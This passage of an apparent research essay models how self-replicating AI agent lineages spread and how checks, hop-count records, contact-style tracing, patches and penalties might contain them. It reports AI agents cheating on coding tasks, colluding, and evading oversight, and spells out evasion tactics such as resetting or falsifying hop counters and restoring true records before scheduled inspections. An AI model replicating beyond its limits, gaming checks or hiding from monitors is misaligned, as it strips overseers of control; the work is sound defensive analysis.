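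One copy an hour is a plausible speed. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* puts the rate for Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, at 1.8 infections an hour. The doubling time of about 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator corresponds to 0.78 copies an hour. At that speed, the lineage would grow about 110-fold during a six-hour delay.

Delay has the same effect on outbreaks of disease. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, simulated outbreaks under several monitoring systems and derived an approximate formula for the average number of cases at detection:

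E[C] ≈ d · R₀^g / p.

In this formula, d is the number of cases a system must find before it raises the alarm, p is the chance that it tests a given infected person, R₀ is the number of people each case infects on average, and g is the delay in generations of infection. Doubling the share of people tested halves the number of cases at detection, while each further generation of delay multiplies it by R₀. In simulations, routine testing of hospital patients in Wuhan would have caught COVID-19 at about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, which is a third fewer but only about three days earlier.

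The alarm threshold, d, matters for agents too. A checker may wait for a second altered record before raising the alarm, in case the first was a mistake. With daily checks, there would then be 49 copies on average instead of 25.

The average outbreak is also a poor basis for planning. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80 percent, because in some runs the worm found several targets early by luck. They therefore designed for the 95th percentile, arguing that a defence built for the average case would regularly fail. They concluded that containment would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths across the internet.

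By the same standard, someone planning for daily checks should expect 74 copies at first detection rather than 25. After a six-hour delay, those 74 copies would grow to about 30,000.

### Removing only the copy found

Now suppose that the checker responds immediately, but removes only the copy it has found. The chance q that the lineage eventually dies out follows from its first event. With probability δ/(λ+δ), a checker removes the first copy before it has made another, and the lineage ends. Otherwise there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

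q = δ/(λ+δ) + λ/(λ+δ) · q².

The solutions are 1 and δ/λ, and the probability that the lineage dies out is the smaller of the two. When δ is below λ, that is δ/λ, which is 1/24, or about 4 percent, with daily checks. Almost all of that is the chance that a checker reaches the first copy before it makes a second. If the lineage survives this early period, removals only lengthen its doubling time from 42 minutes to 43.

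To be sure of ending the lineage, checkers have to inspect each copy at least as often as it copies itself, which here means hourly. Qu and colleagues give the same threshold from the agent's side, saying that a lineage can persist when its spawning rate exceeds the takedown rate.

That condition makes survival possible but not certain. If takedowns run at 90 percent of the spawning rate, a lineage that starts from a single copy dies out 90 percent of the time. Once it has reached 25 copies, all 25 lines have to die out, which has a 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent, chance of happening.

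Checkers who increase their efforts after the first detection are in this second position. Trapman and Bootsma considered outbreaks in which the rates of infection and detection change once people know about the disease. Suppose checks are daily until a checker finds and removes the first copy, and checkers then inspect and remove the others at 90 percent of the copying rate. The chance of ending the lineage, averaged over its possible sizes, is about 29 percent. With the same effort from the beginning, the chance would have been 90 percent.

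The rates in Qu and colleagues' condition also have to be per copy, and a response team may not be able to maintain a constant rate per copy as the lineage grows. A team that can find and remove ten copies an hour will tend to shrink a lineage of five, but a lineage of 20 will tend to keep growing. With daily checks, the lineage has more than ten copies at first detection in about two-thirds of cases.

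Cleaning a host does not help for long if the agent can come back. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses measured success rates to project how an attack would spread among AI agents that can be reinfected after cleaning. Even if operators found and cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, between 37 and 58 percent would remain infected, depending on the AI model.

### Hosts that nobody checks

So far, every copy has had the same chance of meeting a checker, but some copies will run on machines that nobody checks. Let each copy make R others on average before it stops, with a share u of them landing on unchecked machines. Suppose also that checkers remove every copy on the other machines at once, before it can copy itself.

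Each copy on an unchecked host then produces an average of R·u children that also land on unchecked hosts. If R·u is above 1, the spread can continue despite perfect checks everywhere else. With R = 20, u must stay below 5 percent to prevent this. Takashita's threshold for launch permits is the same, with an approved request in place of an unchecked host. If every copy makes exactly 20 others, a lineage that starts on an unchecked host has about a 33 percent chance of continuing indefinitely when u is 6 percent, and about an 82 percent chance when u is 10 percent.

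R depends on how long an unchecked copy keeps running. At one copy an hour, a copy that runs for 20 hours makes 20 others, and u has to stay below 5 percent. A copy that runs for 30 days makes 720 others, and u has to stay below 0.14 percent. Neglected machines can stay neglected for longer than that. According to Moore and colleagues, most hosts took 16 days to be patched against the flaw that Code Red used, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks.

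Removal also changes where the surviving copies are. Checkers remove copies only from the hosts they check, so the copies on the other hosts make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose that 5 percent of new copies land on unchecked hosts and run there indefinitely, and that each copy still makes one new copy an hour. The lineage then settles into the following pattern:

| Average time before checkers remove a copy from a checked host | Share of running copies on unchecked hosts | Doubling time of the lineage |
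|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 42 minutes |
| One day | 5% | 43 minutes |
| One hour | 22% | 3.1 hours |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 10.6 hours |
| Immediate removal | 100% | 13.9 hours |

Frequent checks give people far more time by lengthening the doubling time from 42 minutes to 14 hours. But as the checks improve, checkers see a smaller share of the copies that remain. In the last row, every running copy is on a host they never check, and they find only the new copies that land on checked hosts.

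A run of days without a discovery is therefore weak evidence that the lineage has ended. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) describes a similar problem in epidemics. When health authorities miss some cases, the disease can keep spreading during long gaps between detected cases, so one outbreak looks like several.

Lowering R works as well as lowering u, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an altered copy. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) applied a branching process to worms that try internet addresses at random. About 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable to Code Red, so an infected machine needed about 11,930 attempts on average to find one. If every machine is limited to contacting that many different addresses over a period of weeks, each infected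 machine infects at most one other on average, and the worm dies out. A limit of 10,000 would keep the total number of infected machines below 360 with 99 percent probability.

Such a limit resembles a lifetime counter that the host or its network keeps. It has to apply to nearly every machine, and a host that nobody checks may well lack the limit too. It also depends on the worm trying many addresses for each vulnerable host it finds. An agent that studies its targets before attacking might need only a few dozen attempts to find a vulnerable one, and ordinary programs contact more addresses than that.

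### Where the assumptions fail

These results assume that copies multiply and meet checkers at constant rates, never run out of hosts, and behave independently, none of which is quite true.

Assuming a constant copying rate makes the modeled lineage grow too fast. In the model, a new copy can make another within seconds, while each replication in the tests by Air and colleagues took 30 to 60 minutes. If every replication took exactly one hour, the lineage would double each hour. With daily checks, the mean number of copies at first detection would then be about 18 instead of 25, and a six-hour delay would multiply the lineage by 64 instead of 400.

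A constant rate of checking causes the opposite error, because it allows a checker to find a copy the moment the copy starts. In *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) modelled a more realistic case, the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus in Britain. They assumed that laboratories sampled and sequenced about 1 percent of infections, on average seven days after the person became infected. If sampling were immediate, about 95 infections would have occurred on average by the first sample. With the delay, their simulations gave an average of 159.

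But the shape of the distribution hardly changed. The simulated sizes had a standard deviation of 158 and a 95th percentile of 476, almost exactly what a geometric distribution with a mean of 159 would give. Czuppon and colleagues say it is an open question whether the distribution stays geometric in general when the rate of detection varies. Trapman and Bootsma's simulations suggest that it does not always stay geometric when people have a latent period, when they are infected but not yet infectious.

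Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, modeled mass screening at fixed intervals instead of random checks, using a test that rarely detects an infection in its first few days. For a COVID-19 outbreak in the Chinese city of Xi'an, their model gives an average of 2.9 days to first detection with screening twice a day and 7.5 days with weekly screening. Detection therefore took only 2.6 times as long with one-fourteenth as many screenings. Similarly, weekly checks delay the discovery of an agent by only a couple of hours.

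Lv and colleagues also calculated that if doctors found cases only when sick people sought care, 39 people would be infected at first detection, 28 of them still in the latent period. A copy still downloading its weights is in a similar state, and a checker that inspects only running agents would miss it.

Fixed schedules are particularly bad if every check happens at the same time. If all hosts run their daily inspection at midnight and a copy resets its counter at noon, there would be about 163,000 copies by midnight in the constant-rate model, although the inspection would then find every copy on the checked hosts at once. If each host inspected at a different time of day, somebody would probably find the lineage within a few hours.

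Assuming unlimited targets makes the later copy counts too high. The 10,000 copies after a six-hour delay would need 10,000 suitable hosts, but the network in the Toronto experiment had 33 machines. The assumption has much less effect on the number of copies at first detection. With daily checks and only 100 suitable hosts, copying would slow as the hosts filled up, and there would be about 20 copies on average instead of 25.

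*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports this slowdown in experiments with an attack that spreads between AI agents through shared memory. As infected agents ran out of others to infect, each went on to infect fewer than one other agent on average. Total infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

Growth could also speed up as the lineage gets larger. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that work together to break into machines. In their model, a population grows when κ·p(N) exceeds μ, where p(N) is the chance that N collaborating agents succeed in a joint attempt, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost during each attempt. Suppose each success doubles the population (κ = 1) and 10 percent of the agents are lost in each attempt (μ = 0.1). If 20 agents succeed in 5 percent of attempts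 and 200 agents in 15 percent, the group of 20 shrinks and the group of 200 grows.

For collaborating agents, a constant rate would therefore overstate the danger from a small lineage and understate the danger from a large one. Early detection would be worth more than in the simple model, because checkers might push a small lineage back below the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not estimate the critical size for real agents. They also assume that large and small populations lose the same share of their members, although larger groups may be easier to detect.

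Copies are unlikely to make equal numbers of further copies. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 percent of the infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of the infections. Uneven spread makes a lineage more likely to die out early. If each copy makes two others on average and the number varies only by chance (a Poisson distribution), the lineage has about a 20 percent chance of dying out. If the number varies more widely around the same average, so that a third of copies make none, that chance can be 50 percent.

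Lineages that survive tend to have started fast, so an average over all lineages understates the survivors' early growth rate. Czuppon and colleagues found that this effect is measurable, but that uneven growth between lineages mattered less for the date of first detection than the share of cases that laboratories sampled.

Independence is probably the model's most harmful assumption. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster, and that shared causes can shift the threshold for spread. Checks can cluster too. Suppose half of all lineages stay among hosts that checkers inspect twice a day, and the other half stay among hosts that nobody inspects. The average is still one check per copy per day. In the inspected half, an average of 13 copies exist when a checker first finds one, which looks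 better than the 25 the model predicts, but checkers never find the lineages in the other half.

The same clustering can let the spread continue even when the share of unchecked hosts is below the 5 percent threshold. The spread depends on where the children of copies on unchecked hosts land, and a copy in a neglected office network may find mostly other neglected machines. If half of its 20 children land on unchecked hosts, R·u is 10 and the spread continues, even if only 3 percent of all machines on the internet are unchecked.

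## What finding one altered copy is worth

If a checker removes one copy from a lineage of 25, the other 24 keep copying themselves. Finding an altered copy achieves more than that only if someone can use the evidence. An investigator might use the copy's record to trace its relatives, or work out how the agent breaks into machines and close that route to every copy. The prospect of discovery might also discourage people, and perhaps agents, from resetting the counter.

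### The history inside Stuxnet

Investigators traced the Stuxnet worm through a record it carried. Unknown attackers built it to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Factories often keep the computers that program such equipment off the internet, so the worm spread on USB keys and over local networks. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported it on June 17, 2010, about a year after the earliest known infection.

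Each time Stuxnet infected a machine, it added the time, the computer's name and its domain name to a list inside itself. The domain name often identifies the organisation. The next copy inherited the list, so every sample effectively carried a hop record of the machines that led to it.

The security company Symantec used these lists to reconstruct the spread in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). From 3,280 samples, the analysts traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had targeted one organisation in three separate months. At another organisation, someone had plugged the same infected USB key into three computers within about five hours.

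Each sample listed only its own ancestors, not its siblings or descendants, so the analysts had to combine many samples to see the tree. In September 2010 they had too few, and the histories were "largely useless", as Symantec put it when it announced the update. Six other companies, including Microsoft and Kaspersky, then contributed their samples. The reconstruction appeared in February 2011, eight months after the discovery. The analysts thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack long before then.

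Stuxnet's record was not tamper-evident. The worm scrambled the entries with a fixed value, which anyone who studied the code could reverse, and it used no signatures or hash chain. Someone with a copy could have deleted entries or added an innocent company's name. Thousands of samples agree, which is fairly good evidence against later editing, because a change on one machine would have reached only that machine's descendants. Their agreement is no evidence against entries that were false before the worm spread. The attackers presumably wanted the list for their own use and had no reason to falsify it, but an agent evading a hop limit has a reason to falsify its counter.

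Stuxnet also limited its own spread. It deleted itself from a USB key once the key had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped copying it to new keys after 21 days. Symantec still counted about 100,000 infected hosts by September 29, 2010. The three-computer limit applied to each key separately, so every newly infected computer could load more keys, each able to infect three more computers. The 21 days apparently restarted on each computer too, which is the fresh-hour problem again. Neither limit applied to spreading over a network.

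Copies also carried a stop date that applied to the whole lineage, after which the worm would no longer install itself. In the version the dossier mainly describes, that date was June 24, 2012. This resembles a lease that child copies inherit, except that it depended on the infected computer's clock.

### Finding parents and siblings

Symantec traced Stuxnet to learn where it came from. Tracing can also slow a lineage's spread if investigators reach the related copies quickly enough. Epidemiologists have studied this in contact tracing, where health workers look for whoever infected a patient and anyone the patient infected.

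Suppose that a checker meets each copy once a day on average, a rate δ of 1/24 an hour, and removes it. Suppose also that a discovery leads investigators to the copy's parent with probability p. A parent with m running children then faces a total removal rate of

δ + pδm,

because a check on any child can expose it. With ten running children and p at 0.8, the parent can expect to last 2.7 hours instead of 24.

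Siblings also raise each other's risk of removal. In the model in *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups* (Zhang and Favero, 2024), a diagnosis leads health workers to others infected at the same gathering. A person with i − 1 infectious siblings therefore faces an extra removal rate of (i − 1)δp. For agents, the equivalent of a gathering is a batch of copies that one parent launches together.

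If copies launch batches of ten, on average every ten hours, each copy makes an average of 24 others before a daily check removes it. If finding one member of a batch always leads to the other nine, checkers reach some member of the batch ten times as often as they reach any particular one. Each copy then lasts 2.4 hours on average and makes only 2.4 others, a tenfold reduction that still lets the lineage grow. This tracing has no effect if the parent launches its copies one at a time.

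A carried record makes it easier to find a copy's parent than its siblings. The record lists the copy's ancestors, as Stuxnet's did, so investigators looking for siblings have to search the parent's host for a record of its other launches. If the agent controls that host, it may have deleted the record of those launches.

Parents are worth finding, however. Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, derived an approximate formula for the average number of people each patient infects when health workers trace contacts in both directions:

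R − ½ · p · q · R(R + 1) · e^(−T/D).

Here R is the average number of people each case infects without tracing, q is the share of cases whose discovery starts a trace, T is a fixed delay before health workers reach the contacts, and D is the average infectious period without tracing. In R(R + 1), the R² term comes from tracing back to the person who infected the patient, and the R term comes from tracing forward. If R is 2, backward tracing provides two-thirds of the benefit.

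*The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) gives another reason to trace backwards: people differ in how many contacts they have, which makes tracing back very good at discovering superspreading events. A parent with many children is easier to find because any of them might lead investigators to it. The same should hold for agents if a few copies cause most of the spread, as they did in the shared-memory attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

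Delay can remove most of the benefit. The following figures use R = 2, q = 0.9 and p = 0.3, for which the formula agreed well with Müller and Koopmann's simulations:

| Delay before reaching contacts | Average number each case infects |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Half the average infectious period | 1.51 |
| One infectious period | 1.70 |
| Two infectious periods | 1.89 |
| No tracing at all | 2.00 |

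The delay matters more when copies run for less time. If copies run for a day on average, a six-hour delay removes about a fifth of the benefit. If they run for two hours and then move on, the same delay removes 95 percent, because most of the related copies have left before anyone arrives.

Investigators have some time before a new copy can spread. In Müller and Koopmann's model, a tracing delay does not harm forward tracing if it is no longer than the latent period. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to install each copy. An investigator with the parent's launch log would have about that long to reach a new child before it could copy itself.

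### Where a reset breaks the trail

This assumes the links between relatives are intact. Barlow (2020), in *A branching process with contact tracing*, gives each link a fixed probability of being untraceable. Tracers start from any detected case and follow traceable links in both directions until none remain. If every link is traceable, the first detection ends the outbreak.

A broken link hides everyone beyond it until health workers independently detect a case there. Barlow calls the first person beyond the break a cluster seed. Each cluster grows until a detection removes it, and it may leave new seeds. The outbreak is certain to die out only if each cluster leaves no more than one seed on average.

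If each copy makes two children and checkers detect 10 percent of copies as soon as they start, the average copy still makes 1.8 children, so without tracing the lineage can continue indefinitely. By Barlow's theorem, tracing is certain to end the lineage if no more than about 7 percent of the links are broken. If detection comes one generation later, that limit falls to just under 4 percent.

Resetting a record creates such a gap. Suppose the copy on Dogwood replaces its record with a new one that starts there. If a checker later finds one of that copy's descendants, investigators can trace the record back to Dogwood and may find the other descendants, but nothing in the record leads to Cedar, Birch or Ash.

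An agent with a limit of four hops has to reset its record regularly. If each copy makes two more and every copy at hop 4 resets its record, each cluster consists of the 15 copies at hops 0 to 3. The chance that checkers detect none of them is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. A cluster that escapes detection leaves 16 copies at hop 4, each of which starts a new cluster. Each cluster therefore produces an average of 3.3 new ones, so the lineage can survive even if investigators follow every surviving link perfectly and without delay.

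Other evidence may still link the copy on Dogwood to Cedar. If Cedar's hypervisor logged the launch on Dogwood, investigators who start from Cedar can find the child however it altered its own record. Dogwood's network logs may also contain the address the copy came from. Detecting the false record at least gives investigators a reason to look for this evidence, since they would otherwise take Dogwood for the origin.

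### Repairs that reach copies nobody has found

Investigators do not have to find a copy to make life harder for it. After VirusBlokAda's report, other companies studied Stuxnet and closed several of the routes it used:

| Date in 2010 | Repair |
|---|---|
| July 13 | Symantec's antivirus software starts to detect the worm specifically |
| July 16 | Verisign revokes a stolen certificate that made one of the worm's drivers look legitimate |
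| July 22 | Verisign revokes a second stolen certificate |
| August 2 | Microsoft patches the flaw that let the worm spread from USB keys |
| September 14 | Microsoft patches a flaw in the Windows print spooler |
| October 12 | Microsoft patches a flaw that gave the worm administrative control |

These repairs protected any computer that received them, including many whose owners had never heard of Stuxnet. Analysts can learn a lot from a captured copy, as they did with the print spooler flaw. A security magazine had described the flaw in April 2009, but nobody had noticed an attack that used it, and it stayed unpatched for 17 months. Symantec identified it in August 2010 by taking the worm apart.

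Defenders also redirected the two web addresses from which the attackers controlled Stuxnet. Infected computers kept contacting those addresses, so Symantec could identify the computers and work with emergency response teams to warn their owners. Symantec counted the 100,000 hosts this way, far more than the 12,000 infections in the histories, but the method missed computers that could not reach the internet. Reports of new infections from Iran stopped on August 22, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections while the worm was still spreading.

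An attacker with spare tools can outlast some repairs. The day after Verisign revoked the first stolen certificate, the security firm ESET found a driver signed with the second. AI agents may have many more spare tools, because they can look for flaws as they spread. In Palisade's chain of four machines, the agent used a different flaw at every hop. If an agent makes 20 copies on average through ten equally useful flaws, patching one flaw everywhere lowers the average to 18. The average has to fall below one to end the spread.

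Revoking credentials may work better. If a lineage relies on one stolen password or one account with an AI company, cancelling it affects every copy that uses it. The same applies to signing keys. If investigators learn from one forged record that the agent has Birch's private key, they can publish this so that every host and service can refuse records that depend on Birch's signature. Even copies that no checker has examined will then fail their next admission check. Honest agents that passed through Birch will fail too, unless an outside timestamp proves that Birch signed their entries before the theft.

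Most of these repairs do not depend on whether the copy's record is intact. Analysts did not need evidence of tampering to recognise Stuxnet as an intruder, and they could have learned about the same flaws from a copy with no history at all. The altered record matters more for an agent that has permission to spread, such as one a company runs at several cloud providers. Finding a copy of that agent is routine, so a failed signature may be the only reason anyone investigates it.

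### The chance of being caught

Even if a discovery comes too late to stop one lineage, it might deter people from releasing the next. Someone who weighs the consequences will not reset a counter if

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from the reset.

Suppose an operator gains $1,000 by running a saved allowance twice. In the earlier example, with two clones and a 10 percent chance of inspecting each, checkers had a 1 percent chance of finding the conflict. The penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a shared log raised the chance of finding the conflict to 50 percent, a penalty just over $2,000 would be enough.

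Cryptographers have built protocols around this calculation. They used to assume that participants either follow the rules, perhaps while snooping on the data, or cheat in any way they can. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a type in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies and politicians for whom the embarrassment would be too damaging.

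Two parties can run a calculation together without revealing their private data to each other. One of them prepares a scrambled program, much like the one-time programs of Goldwasser and colleagues, and could cheat by preparing a faulty one. One protocol therefore requires it to prepare two. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining one. A cheat who tampers with one of the two has a 50 percent chance of being caught. With ten programs, nine of them opened, the chance is 90 percent. The simplest version takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules.

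Aumann and Lindell call this chance the deterrence factor, ε. Their definition has to apply it to each attempt to cheat, since someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught in half of all runs. It also has to cover people who accept some risk, because a definition limited to those who never risk detection would offer no protection from someone willing to take a one-in-a-million chance. The protocol must also never accuse an honest party. However, the protocol does not prevent cheating, and a cheat who isn't caught may obtain the other party's private data.

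A hop record falls short of this standard in two ways. First, an agent can avoid checkers altogether, whereas everyone who takes part in Aumann and Lindell's protocol faces the random check. A compulsory admission check comes closer. It will nearly always catch a changed number, but without an outside log it may have no chance of catching a restored snapshot. Second, a broken link between Birch's and Cedar's entries does not prove which of them cheated. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stronger kind of protocol, which produces a certificate that proves who cheated and that anyone can check. Two signed divisions of the same allowance would serve as such a certificate.

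### Enforcing a rule or punishing a breach

Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán asked in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (1998) why the owner of a mobile agent should believe that a host will follow its published policy. One possible reason is "control and punishment", where the owner relies on inspectors and courts to make a breach unprofitable. Another is policy enforcement, where tamper-proof hardware makes a breach impossible. These two approaches correspond closely to tamper-evidence and tamper-prevention.

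Wilhelm and his co-authors prefer enforcement to punishment. They argue that the threat of punishment does little to deter an offender who is very unlikely to be caught. People also perceive punishment differently, and someone with little to lose may risk years in prison for a large gain. When an employee misuses data for private reasons, it is hard to decide whether to punish the employee, the company or both. And punishment comes too late if the harm is irreparable, as in the collapse of Barings Bank, whose officials had trusted their trader.

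That last objection is especially serious for copying. A court can fine an operator for an extra copy, but the fine does not remove the copy from an unchecked machine. Still, Wilhelm and colleagues concede that hardware can probably enforce only some of a policy's rules. For the rest, they suggest frequent, thorough inspections by specialised companies.

Punishment for copying can work only if the operator has something to lose, such as a registered company, a cloud account and customers. A provider could also require a deposit before it runs a self-replicating agent, and keep the money if the agent's record turned out to be false. These measures would not deter an anonymous operator who pays in cryptocurrency and never intended to run the agent under a real name.

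Penalizing the owner of a host is more complicated. A cloud provider that knowingly signs false entries can lose its customers' trust, and other providers can refuse its signatures. But an agent may instead have broken into the host and signed the false entries with stolen keys. Penalties for poor security might encourage owners to patch their machines, but they might also encourage an owner who finds an altered copy to delete it without reporting it, which would deprive investigators of the evidence.

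Losing one copy does the agent little harm. With a limit of four hops and two children per copy, a reset allows 30 further copies. If a checker is certain to find the copy that made the reset, but removes only that copy, the lineage loses one program and gains 30. Better detection cannot make the reset a net loss. To do that, the penalty has to fall on the whole lineage, for example through Zhu and Wang's ledger, which can cancel the permissions of every descendant at once. Even then, the threat affects only copies that need those permissions.

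### Do AI models respond to being watched?

The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs the chance of detection, or behaves as if it did. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the prospect of detection stops an agent from resetting a copying counter. Several experiments in 2026 tested how AI models respond to warnings about monitoring in other tasks, with mixed results.

The clearest effect comes from *Truthgate* (2026), which gave coding agents tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A notice about monitoring reduced the number of tasks on which one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models cheated from 22 to 8 out of 60, a change too large to be chance. However, stating the rule without mentioning an observer also reduced cheating, so the model may have treated the notice as an instruction rather than a threat. The agents also did not behave much like covert adversaries,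 as they had disclosed all 46 cheats that a person checked.

Other experiments found less:

- Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating in *CheatBench* (2026) but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that voiced a suspicion that somebody was testing their honesty cheated no less than the others.
- In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that an auditor would review their chat changed what they wrote there, but they cheated only slightly less. This was an exploratory result.
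- *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that warnings about monitoring generally reduced collusion between agents in a market, but only marginally. In one case, agents colluded significantly more after learning that somebody would monitor their thoughts.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested AI agents in a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Human players contribute more when they can punish those who give little, but adding punishment did not increase the AI agents' contributions at any model size tested.

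Models can respond strongly to incentives when the expected payoffs are calculated for them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose how to report the factors behind an answer. Hiding a factor had the higher expected payoff when auditors concentrated on the factors a model reported, while honest reporting did when the choice of audit did not depend on the report. The models overwhelmingly chose the option with the highest payoff when the expected payoffs were printed beside the options, but they chose the honest report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule.

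This suggests that checkers of hop records should choose some agents to inspect regardless of the count they report. If checkers inspect mainly the agents that report high counts, an agent can avoid inspection by reporting a low one. In the paper's simulations, when auditors made at least 10 percent of their checks independent of the report, honest reporting was the best choice for a perfect optimiser in 98.4 percent of cases.

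Penalties during training are different because they change the model itself and may teach it to hide. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies criminologists' theories of deterrence to recent incidents involving AI agents and finds no sign that the agents anticipated punishment. The closest parallel is with offenders who respond to penalties by changing how they offend. Anthropic, for example, found that when training put grading pressure on the reasoning of one line of models, that reasoning became much less useful for monitoring. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. An agent trained on the results of its record checks might become better at passing them.

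The evidence so far supports including a warning, since it takes only one sentence and sometimes works. But a warning is much too weak to support a hop limit on its own. People can rely on deterrence only when the ones being deterred are other people.

### Surprise inspections

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worried that tiny machines built molecule by molecule might copy themselves out of control. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) recommended a similar division of labour, with preventive controls for the machines and a mixture of professional standards, inspections and penalties for the people who build them.

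One preventive control was a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine contains no building instructions and must receive them, encrypted, from outside. Another was a "vitamin architecture", in which the machine needs a substance that does not occur in nature. Both resemble a hardware-held key for an AI model's weights, because a copy cannot reproduce without the instructions or the substance.

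To get people to follow the guidelines, Jacobstein suggested that later versions might use random inspections, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. He expected enforcement to be "inherently imperfect", but unpredictable inspections with predictable and swift consequences might still be better than the alternatives.

Inspections should be unpredictable because an agent can prepare for a scheduled one. Suppose a provider inspects the copy on Dogwood every day at noon. The copy can save its true record, use a false one from 13:00 to 19:00 to start new copies elsewhere, and restore the true one before the next inspection, so the noon check has no chance of catching it. If the provider instead inspects at random, with a 1 in 24 chance every hour, it still averages one inspection a day, but the chance of an inspection during those six hours is about 23 percent. Any penalty more than about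 4.4 times the gain would then deter an operator who weighs the risk.

Swift consequences can cut off running copies as well as deter operators. If a failed inspection automatically suspends the lineage's permissions, the copies that depend on them lose service while the lineage is still small. A fine three months later may deter the next operator, but it doesn't stop the copies already running.

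Jacobstein did not expect inspections to stop everyone. He wrote that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would still leave the 0.01 percent who ignored it. He proposed countering them with an active "immune system" that would detect and deactivate rogue machines, but warned that attackers might turn such a system against itself.
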